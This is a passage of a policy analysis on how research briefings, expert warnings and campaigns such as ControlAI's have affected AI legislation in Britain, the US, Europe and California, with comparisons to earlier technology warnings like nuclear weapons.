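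In three more experiments, professional lobbyists emailed about 200 legislators in a northern state and asked them to tweet their support for higher education funding. Hardly any did, whether or not they received research on the subject. Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking their staff to dinner, but not by talking to staff in the capitol building.

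Some people also get meetings more easily than others. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. Senior officials made themselves available considerably more often when the organisation revealed in its request that the visitors were donors.

### Mayors and reminder letters

The best evidence that a seminar can change policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment at a 2016 convention for 1,818 newly elected and re-elected mayors. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on collecting more tax. An instructor explained that reminder letters make people more likely to pay, went through the trials that had shown this, and gave the mayors a short printed summary.

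About 38 percent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers telephoned town halls to ask whether they sent reminders. In the control group, 31.7 percent of towns did. Attending the session raised the chance that a town sent them by 10.3 percentage points.

Hjort and colleagues couldn't simply compare mayors who came with mayors who didn't, because those who give up 45 minutes for research may run their towns differently anyway. They compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones and, in essence, calculated

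effect of attending = (adoption among invited − adoption among uninvited) / share of invited mayors who attended.

An effect of 10.3 points on those who attended therefore means invited towns were about 3.9 points more likely to send reminders (0.379 × 10.3). The 10.3-point estimate has a margin of error of 10.4 points, so it just misses the usual standard for ruling out chance.

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 local officials, mostly mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, and then showed them the result of a real study. On average the officials changed their estimates, and they gave no less weight to results that contradicted their beliefs. About a quarter didn't change their estimates. This is more hopeful than the Danish experiment on privatisation, perhaps because few politicians have a party position on how much a programme raises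 test scores.

### What made the information useful

In Zelizer's first experiment and in Brazil, politicians learned something relevant to a decision they could make themselves. A legislator could cosponsor a bill the same day, and a mayor could send letters without asking anyone's permission. The letters cost little and annoyed few people. The information also came through an organisation that the politicians' colleagues ran.

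None of the experiments tested all of these conditions separately, so we can't say how much each contributed. Hearing that reminder letters exist may have been enough for the Brazilian mayors, even without the research. But the failure of the campaigner's briefings suggests that the source matters, and the fate of the scholarship bill suggests that cost does too.

A warning about superintelligence usually has none of these advantages. A single legislator who believes the warning can't do much about the danger, the laws that would help could cost powerful companies a great deal, and the person giving the warning often works for a campaign. The mayors heard how much extra tax the letters would probably bring in, but nobody can tell a senator how far a given law would reduce the risk of extinction. So we should expect a briefing on AI to change policy less than these briefings did, even if it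 completely convinces the legislator.

### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

The best-known attempt to educate legislators about AI took place in the US Senate in 2023. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, argued that ordinary committee hearings would not be enough. He organised nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. More than 150 people from companies, universities, unions and civil rights groups took part.

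The first forum brought together Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Sam Altman and other technology executives, along with union leaders and researchers. More than 60 senators attended. They could submit written questions but could not question the guests directly, and the organisers kept out the press and the public. When Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand, which was easy to do because it committed nobody to a particular rule.

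Some senators disliked the arrangement. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that technology billionaires were influencing the Senate behind closed doors. Josh Hawley, a Republican, stayed away and compared the event to a cocktail party for big technology companies.

Later forums covered subjects such as jobs, elections, copyright and national security. One dealt with extreme risks, and its guests included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so senators had a chance to hear the case for existential risk from people who believe it.

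In May 2024 the four organisers published a "roadmap" for AI policy. The roadmap, which was not a bill, called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and asked Senate committees to consider laws on many other subjects. Committees then approved several narrow bills, including some on deceptive AI content in elections, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a broad AI law. Later that year the next Congress banned publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The push for that law came largely from teenage victims and their families, not from the forums.

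The forums are the best example for the claim that seminars achieve little, but we can't know what the Senate would have done without them. Schumer's party also lost its majority in November 2024, which would have slowed his plans in any case. And the forums lacked most of what made the briefings in Brazil useful. Senators heard from guests with opposing interests and had no particular bill to decide on, so even those who left alarmed had no specific measure to support.

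### One lawmaker at a time

ControlAI is a non-profit group that wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Its staff meet British politicians individually, explain the risk of extinction, and ask each of them to support a short public statement. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who leads this work, describes 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Politicians attended 126 of these in person, and only their staff attended the other 14.

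Nearly all the figures on the campaign come from ControlAI or its associates. The fullest account is by lgonza and a co-author, who belong to the Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft, and they recommend that donors give ControlAI more money. They disclose all this.

By their count, 125 politicians had signed by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. Of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting, about 48.5 percent signed afterwards. ControlAI had started with no contacts in parliament and had about three staff working on the campaign.

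The briefings differ from the forums in format as well as size. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes briefings that last about 45 minutes and avoid jargon so that politicians can repeat the argument to colleagues and voters. They start with the 2023 statement on extinction and its famous signatories. Politicians read down the list of names before García Martínez explains why those people are worried.

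That is an appeal to expert opinion, which did worst in AI Impacts' test of arguments. Perhaps it is useful to politicians because, unlike anonymous survey respondents, they may have to defend their views to colleagues. A member of parliament who supports an odd-sounding cause can point to Nobel prize winners if a colleague ridicules it.

The briefings also had to suggest actions politicians could take. One politician interrupted an explanation to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now mentions possible next steps earlier in the conversation. This fits research showing that frightening messages work better when they include advice on how to act.

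### Did the campaign keep speeding up?

When ControlAI first showed its statement to parliamentary staff and members of parliament, they predicted that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. They were wrong, but support grew slowly at first. García Martínez reports that it rose steadily from about 10 supporters to 40 or 50, then accelerated as supporters introduced their colleagues and more voters wrote in.

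The published totals roughly support this account up to the end of 2025. By mid-May 2025, about a third of the 70 or so politicians briefed had signed, or around 24 in the first six months (4 a month). ControlAI announced in December that it had passed 100, so it had gained about 11 signatories a month since May. Growth then slowed to about 5 a month, and the total reached 125 in May 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still gave the total as "more than 125" at the end of July.

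These rates are rough, partly because a few early supporters may have signed without a meeting. Still, they don't fit García Martínez's claim in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", at least as measured by signatures. ControlAI may have reached the most receptive politicians first, and its staff may also have spent more time on debates and bills once they had a hundred supporters.

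### Does the meeting persuade them?

The 48.5 percent figure is not comparable with the 5-point effect in Zelizer's experiment. Zelizer subtracted the legislators who would have cosponsored a bill without a briefing, and nobody has done that for ControlAI. Politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation. If 1,000 politicians were invited, 160 accepted and 78 signed, 49 percent of those who attended a meeting would have signed, but only 8 percent of those invited.

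Some politicians also signed without a briefing. If ControlAI held about 160 meetings and 48.5 percent of them led to a signature, about 78 of the 125 signatures came from meetings. The other 47 or so politicians must have signed by email or before their meeting began. lgonza attributes only 5 to 10 signatures directly to emails from voters, so most of the 47 probably signed simply because ControlAI or a colleague asked.

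García Martínez points to two other changes, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. A group that visited parliament in 2026 would probably have found lawmakers more receptive than in 2024, whatever it said.

But selection can't explain the whole result. Many of the politicians knew little about AI beyond occasional use of a chatbot, so they can't all have already been supporters. And no one could have signed a statement that ControlAI had never shown them. ControlAI could measure the effect of its meetings quite easily by inviting a random half of a group of politicians it has not yet approached, and later comparing what the invited and uninvited politicians say and sign.

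### What the signature means

lgonza describes the signatories as recognising the risk of extinction from AI. The statement is more careful than that. It says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, which is simply true. It then says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems.

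A politician could sign this statement while thinking that extinction is very unlikely. Signatories from the governing party were only asking their own ministers to do what they had promised. The statement also doesn't call for ControlAI's real aim, a ban on superintelligence, so the 125 signatures don't show that 125 politicians would vote for one. Signing is still a public act that a politician may have to defend, and some signatories have since called for a ban.

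### Eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They chose well-known, fairly successful ones, which makes ControlAI less likely to stand out. The monthly rates below are calculated from their totals.

| Campaign | Who signed up | Time | Per month | What they supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 politicians | 16 months | 8 | Statement on superintelligence |
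| The Big Ask, from 2005 | 412 members of parliament | 3.5 years | 10 | Motion for a climate law |
| People's Pledge, from 2011 | 87 members of parliament | 1 year | 7 | Referendum on the European Union |
| Zero Hour, from 2020 | 246 members of both houses | 5.5 years | 4 | Climate and Nature Bill |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 politicians | 3 years | 1 | Letters against net zero policies |
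| Results UK, from 1986 | More than 375 politicians | 40 years | Under 1 | Membership of cross-party groups |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 at its peak | 15 years | Under 1 | Broad environmental principles |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 576 | Pledge on Palestine |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 1 year | 18,645 | Promise to vote with the climate in mind |

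The last two are poor comparisons, since councillors far outnumber members of parliament and Greenpeace was recruiting voters. Among the rest, ControlAI's overall rate is near the top, but that rate includes members of the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures, while the two campaigns closest to it count only members of the House of Commons. ControlAI had about 46 members of the Commons, or 3 a month, which is the same rate as Zero Hour and less than half that of the People's Pledge.

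lgonza also estimates that ControlAI reached about 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians. This seems to divide all 125 signatories by the roughly 1,400 members of the two Westminster houses, although 32 of the 125 sit elsewhere. Without them, the share is 6.6 percent.

ControlAI looks better when we allow for its size. Three people working for 16 months is four years of work, so it won about 31 signatures per year of staff time. The Big Ask, a campaign by the environmental group Friends of the Earth, won between 6 and 12. Zero Hour won between 22 and 45, so ControlAI is one of the two most efficient campaigns but not clearly the best. These estimates leave out volunteers, who did much of Zero Hour's work.

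ControlAI also had the hardest subject. By the time the other campaigns began, politicians had been arguing about climate change or Europe for years. According to lgonza, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI started. The comparison is good evidence that a small team can get politicians to take up an unfamiliar danger quickly, but it can't show that their support will last. The number of members of parliament in the Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 to 49 after the 2024 election.

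### From signing to enacting

Signing a statement is a smaller commitment for a politician than speaking in a debate, and a far smaller one than putting forward a law. ControlAI's supporters have done all three. In December 2025 members of parliament called for a ban on superintelligence in debates and newspaper articles. In January 2026 members of the House of Lords raised the threat in two debates, one of them on an international moratorium. Speeches are better evidence of understanding than signatures, because a speaker has to explain the argument and may face a sceptical minister.

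In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament who supports ControlAI, tabled an amendment to a government bill on cybersecurity. The amendment, which he drafted with ControlAI's help, would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It would also require them to report on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligence. Eleven members from three parties sponsored the amendment with him, but by early May the House of Commons had not considered it.

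Later that year, Sobel went further and introduced a bill written by ControlAI. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it would make developing superintelligence a crime punishable by large fines or prison, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. But it was a private member's bill, which an individual politician introduces without government backing. Such bills very rarely become law, because ministers control most of parliament's time.

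The Big Ask, a climate campaign, got past this obstacle. Around 200,000 people wrote to their representatives, more than 100 organisations joined in, and within 18 months the government had announced its own climate bill, which became law in 2008. The campaign had far more staff than ControlAI, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was real. It also asked politicians to sign a motion that was easy to sign. Its success suggests that many weak commitments backed by public pressure can achieve more than a few strong ones.

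ControlAI has begun to build that kind of pressure. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians. It has also taken its briefings abroad. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and several hearings on superintelligence followed. In the United States, with the equivalent of just over one full-time person, it reached 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices in about the same time.

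ControlAI's weakness in Britain is that it mostly briefs politicians who can't decide what the government does. It did brief the prime minister's office, but lgonza counts only about one recorded meeting with a minister between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with at least 530 for the AI industry and its supporters.

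## Why have expert warnings led to so little binding law?

ControlAI approaches politicians individually, but the best-known warnings about AI are three public statements issued since 2023. Their signatories asked for very different things.

### What the warners asked for

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories, who included Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm caused by AI, marking of AI-generated content and public money for safety research.

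The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it proposed no measures. That probably helped it attract the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as some of their critics, since signatories didn't have to agree on a law.

In October 2025 a new statement from the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon signed it, but the heads of those three companies did not.

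None of the experts' boldest requests has been met. No major AI laboratory paused in 2023, and no government has forced a pause or banned superintelligence. Some of the experts' smaller requests have become law.

### Laws in Europe and the American states

The European Union has gone furthest. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and in 2023 lawmakers "scrambled" to extend it to generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control among the risks to examine, but the Act does not forbid superintelligence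 itself.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, asked a group of experts for advice, and in 2025 signed a milder law that drew on their report. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. Experts directly influenced California's binding law, but it was weaker than many of those who warn about extinction wanted.

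Britain's government has promised binding rules for the most powerful systems but has not yet delivered them.

### Control without a law in Washington

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most advanced models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office in January 2025 (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). His administration then spent months dismissing worries about national security and trying to override state safety laws, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Its tone changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

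Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but dropped it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)). On 2 June he signed a scaled-back version, which set up a voluntary scheme to give the government access to the most advanced models 30 days early and ruled out "mandatory governmental licensing".

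Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, as *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) recounts. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. In the meantime, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

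*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Center is a critic of Trump, but the description is more credible because the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reaches the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

A licensing law would normally set out published standards and a way to appeal. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, reports in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration's framework was still secret in October. A future president could also drop the framework as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

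In September, six companies signed an accord with the White House that relies on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as self-regulation. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord is not legally binding, so a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law.

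### Three bills and no vote

Congress has passed no law on severe risks from AI. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one enacted AI law at the end of 2025, the ban on publishing intimate images without consent. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

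By December, members had put forward three stronger proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirements | Backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | One Democrat named |
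| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | One Democrat named |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, liability and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Two Democrats, one Republican |

Expert warnings have therefore had little effect in Congress, and the campaign for a ban has achieved little. The warnings have had an effect in Europe and California, if a law that requires safety plans and incident reports counts as one. White House officials have taken a great deal of control over AI without putting that control into law.

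It is harder to say how much of this the warnings caused. Biden's order, the European amendments and the first international summit on AI safety all came within months of the 2023 statements. But they also came soon after the release of ChatGPT, which would have pushed governments to act anyway. In 2026, a model that could hack seems to have changed minds in the White House more than any letter did.

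### Did the warnings lack a proposal?

According to a theory called the Multiple Streams Framework, a new law becomes likely when a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics come together. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) used this theory to analyse 63 American government documents on AI from 2016 to 2020. Officials often mentioned ethics in their general aims, but most of their specific proposals were for research funding, data and skilled workers.

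Some ethical concerns did lead to proposals. Privacy did better than inequality, and Schiff tentatively suggests that this was because engineers seemed to have a fix for privacy, while reducing inequality might hinder innovation. If so, existential risk is in a poor position, because nobody has a proven technical fix for it and the most direct remedy is to slow the technology down.

One explanation is that the warnings lacked specific proposals. This fits the one-sentence statement of 2023, which gave even lawmakers who agreed with it no measure to vote for. But the pause letter made a specific request and listed further measures, and laboratories ignored the request. California's bill was even more detailed, and the governor vetoed it.

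In September 2026 one senator had a bill for an AI "kill switch", another wanted to ban superintelligence and a third had a safety bill, but senators said that none of these proposals was moving (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). A lack of proposals may help explain why Congress did so little in 2023, but it can't explain the deadlock in 2026.

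Some details of the proposed laws are still missing, though, so a legislator who asks exactly how one would prevent a disaster won't get a full answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews one proposed framework and warns that checks before release will be only as strong as the staff and tools of the agency that runs them. The framework also covers liability for severe harm in a single principle, which somebody would have to turn into a workable rule.

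### Experts who disagree

A legislator who doesn't want to act on a warning can easily find a distinguished computer scientist who rejects it. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) describes a basic dispute over whether AI is a normal technology, like electricity or the car, or something without precedent.

Two bills in Colorado suggest that agreement among experts helps bills win votes. In 2021 the legislature considered a bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms. Insurance associations opposed it, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics testified on a bill to restrict facial recognition, all in support. Jacobson and colleagues report that this bill was stricter in some ways than the insurance bill, yet more Republicans voted for it.

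The academics may have made it easier for Republicans to support the bill. But the two bills also dealt with different industries and harms, so the comparison can't show how much the academics mattered.

Europe and California passed laws even though experts were just as divided there. Disagreement among experts may affect how strict a law is more than whether it passes, since a legislator who doubts that AI could cause extinction can still support requiring incident reports but is unlikely to support a ban on superintelligence.

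### Warners who build the technology

Musk signed the pause letter in the same month he founded the AI company xAI. In 2023 OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models while continuing to develop them. Such contradictions may help explain why warnings from company heads did little to persuade the conservatives in Engagious' focus groups.

Distrust of AI companies can also be a reason to regulate them. A voter who thinks a company is exaggerating its product's power may still want someone else to check its safety claims, as most Americans do. Distrust is therefore a better explanation for people discounting warnings than for Congress not passing a law.

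### Who meets the minister

When few voters follow a complicated issue, officials tend to settle it with specialists and companies. The political scientist William Gormley called this "board room politics". Most voters rank AI below other issues, so one would expect companies to strongly influence AI policy.

The best British evidence comes from lgonza and a co-author, who counted ministers' meetings about AI in official records from October 2024 to December 2025. They found 530, including 314 at the technology department, or about five a week there. The department held 8.7 meetings with industry for every one with anyone else. Google and its laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings, more than the 28 held by all groups outside the industry combined.

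The co-authors' ties to ControlAI give them an interest in showing that its opponents are powerful, but others can check the government records they used. Their total of 314 meetings is a lower bound, because officials don't have to disclose meetings with special advisers or informal contacts. At a ratio of 8.7 to 1, the other group's 28 meetings imply about 244 for industry, which leaves about 40 in neither group.

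The count shows who gets to speak to ministers, but not whether ministers do what they ask. A technology minister would meet Google often even if nobody had proposed a law on AI, for example to discuss a new data centre. To measure influence, researchers would need to compare what the companies asked for with what the government did.

Companies also lose sometimes. Large technology companies wanted a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In Colorado, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce could not stop the insurance bill.

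Industry lobbying can also help a law pass. The American Bail Coalition strongly supported Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial-release software. The software threatened to replace cash bail, the source of its members' income. Jacobson and colleagues think that industries disrupted by AI helped make early state laws possible. Everyone would benefit from avoiding extinction, but no industry has a comparable financial interest in laws to reduce existential risk.

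### Does Congress follow the public?

If companies gain influence over lawmakers when voters pay little attention, more public attention should make a difference. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) tested whether Congress's attention to AI follows the public's. It used data from 2017 to 2019, comprising 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles.

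The first analysis estimated, in essence,

Congress's AI tweets in a week = *a* + *b* × (public AI tweets in that week) + error,

where the error can carry over from one week to the next. When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets about AI than their weekly average of 6.7, an increase of 22 percent. When Congress tweeted more, public tweeting rose by only 2 percent. More coverage in the *New York Times* went with a 13 percent increase in Congress.

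Activity in the same week can't show which group moved first, since a big news story could prompt them all at once. A second analysis tested whether each group's attention predicted the others' in later weeks. Public attention again seemed to lead, and it accounted for about a tenth of the variation in Congress's attention. Congress had no such effect on the public.

The link also seemed to depend on the tweets' subject. It was clear for tweets about innovation and the economy (20 percent) but not for those about ethics (13 percent) or international competition (4 percent). Schiff concludes that the public has no special influence on Congress when raising ethical concerns.

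That conclusion is too strong. The effects for innovation and ethics differ by only 0.2 tweets a week, which could easily be due to chance, judging by the reported significance levels. The public may also have had some influence on ethics that couldn't be detected in three years of sparse data.

People who tweet with the hashtag #AI are also not typical voters, and many of them probably work in technology or marketing. A member of Congress can tweet about AI without supporting any law. The study gives some reason to think that public discussion drew legislators' attention to AI, at least before ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that discussion of extinction would have the same effect, or that legislation would follow.

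### Rivalry with China

Opponents of regulation often argue that rules would let China overtake the United States. When Trump dropped the draft order in May 2026, he said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). His own stated reason for rejecting a particular measure is fairly direct evidence that the rivalry matters. His objection delayed the order by only 12 days, but the final version was weaker.

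Despite the rivalry with China, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict its best models ten days after that. California also passed its law, though it is home to several of the companies expected to beat China. China itself has required companies since 2023 to register many public AI services and assess their security, though its rules focus mainly on content.

The argument from rivalry is much stronger against some measures than others. If the United States alone stopped training more powerful models, Chinese developers could catch up and the danger might remain. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* likewise argues that the restrictions on Anthropic were hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. But an incident report takes an American company a few hours to write and gives a Chinese competitor almost no advantage.

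### How AI becomes a party issue

Early AI bills in the American states often had support from both parties, and Jacobson and colleagues studied four laws to find out when that support breaks down. Legislators tended to agree about dangers that seemed new, such as software whose workings nobody could inspect, but they split when a bill touched on an old dispute between the parties, especially one about race.

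Idaho's bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. After some legislators denied that there was any racial bias to correct, the bill's supporters dropped the proof requirement. They kept only the part giving the public access to information about how the software works, and this narrower version won the unanimous vote.

In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to ask for their consent. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. Some Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

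Loss of control over AI has no obvious connection to race or policing, so both parties might support laws against it, but the remedies are more likely to divide them. A licensing system needs a powerful regulator, and Republicans in the survey by Jacobson and colleagues were about 31 percentage points less willing than Democrats to expand the government's capacity and expertise in AI.

Federal politics in 2026 fit this pattern only partly. In September the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal jointly pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) treats this as unusual. A Republican and a Democrat also wrote the Great American AI Act, the summer's most serious House proposal. It drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan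 AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

Much of the conflict was over a provision in the draft that would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock called the draft the best federal framework so far, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because of this provision.

None of the three proposals from December would override stronger state laws. But the Republican who led an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act had not signed on to the new one, though its sponsor said the two were still talking. Supporters of federal rules may have to choose between keeping strong state laws and winning Republican votes.

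Narrow bills avoid most of these disputes. In January 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to help victims of sexual images made with AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A month earlier, Congress agreed more easily on narrow measures to protect children online than on broad ones, which raised disagreements about state laws and enforcement. Partisanship therefore explains the lack of a broad AI law better than the lack of any AI law.

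### The case for waiting

Some people who understand the warnings still oppose strict laws. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which transformed society without being beyond human control. They expect AI's effects to arrive slowly, because companies and public services take years to reorganise around a new technology, and this would give society time to notice and correct harm.

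Narayanan and Kapoor also think some precautions could make things worse. If governments allowed only a few companies to build advanced AI, those companies would gain a great deal of power, and a failure at one of them could affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks whether or not the attackers use AI.

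They have kept to this position as AI has improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani accept that AI is transformative, expect rapid progress to continue, and take seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research. But they see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change.

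Their argument matters because the value of a law depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a rule would cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and that the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, about one year of the world's output. The rule would be worth

yearly chance × 0.1 × $100 trillion.

If the yearly chance is 1 in 2,000 (roughly 5 percent over a century), the rule is worth $5 billion a year. If the chance is one in a million, it is worth $10 million. Two careful legislators could therefore disagree 500-fold about the rule's value. The "tenth" is also a guess, and a badly designed rule might not reduce the risk at all.

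People who fear extinction can reply that $100 trillion is far too low a value to put on the end of humanity, and that extinction, unlike a bad law, can't be undone. This reply is strong if the rule would work, but weaker if the rule concentrates power or gives people false confidence, since those effects may also be hard to undo.

The White House makes a simpler case for restraint. Its June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation." That is a reason to keep rules light, but it doesn't address what to do if a light rule fails to prevent a disaster.

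Disputed forecasts are a good reason to hesitate over a ban on superintelligence or a licensing system, but not over modest measures such as incident reports and independent audits, which would help settle the dispute. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves call for institutional reform. Congress hasn't passed the modest measures either, so caution like theirs can't justify all of its inaction.

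### What if every legislator believed the warning?

If every member of Congress became convinced that AI had a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, they would surely give AI more time on the House and Senate floors, and few would still trust companies to regulate themselves. A bill that now waits behind a dozen others might get a vote within weeks. Better persuasion could produce a smaller version of this change, above all by convincing legislators who already accept the danger that it deserves priority over other work.

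Even if they were frightened of AI, American legislators would still disagree about whether a federal law should override California's. They would have to find engineers who could test the models, and pay them enough to leave the AI companies. They also couldn't make China accept the same limits. Researchers need better evidence about the danger, because they can't honestly remove the uncertainty just by explaining it better.

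Elections can also undo successful persuasion. The people who convinced Biden's officials that the government should see safety test results lost that policy when the presidency changed hands. A law would have been harder to remove than an executive order, but it would also have taken longer to pass and take effect. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, they would not apply until mid-2028.

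## When were warnings about earlier technologies heeded?

Scientists have warned governments about nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and climate change. Binding rules followed within two years in one case but took decades in others. These differences may help explain why warnings about AI have led to so little binding law.

### Nuclear weapons after Hiroshima

The physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, almost a year before the first atomic test, about the danger of a nuclear arms race. After the bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many of the scientists who had built them campaigned for "international control", meaning a treaty or a world body to govern atomic weapons and the technology behind them.

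The idea became American policy within a year. In March 1946 a government committee, with Robert Oppenheimer leading its technical advisers, produced a detailed plan, and in June the United States presented a modified version to the United Nations. The Soviet Union responded with its own plan, and the negotiations had failed by the end of the year. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined" because the two sides mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world.

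The scientists also tried to win over the public. In an October 1945 poll, only 17 percent of Americans wanted the United Nations Security Council to control the making of atomic bombs, while 85 percent approved of President Truman's use of the bomb. The scientists arranged with the advertising industry for radio programmes to carry announcements from late summer 1946. One told listeners that they were sitting on "a keg of dynamite", and another advised them to read the newspapers and form discussion groups.

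Melillo (2023) argues in *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans* that the campaign failed largely because it gave listeners nothing useful to do, which fits the research on frightening messages. But the announcements began after the Soviet Union had responded with its rival plan, and even better ones were unlikely to change Stalin's aims. Zaidi and Dafoe also think American officials had given up hope of international control by the middle of 1946.

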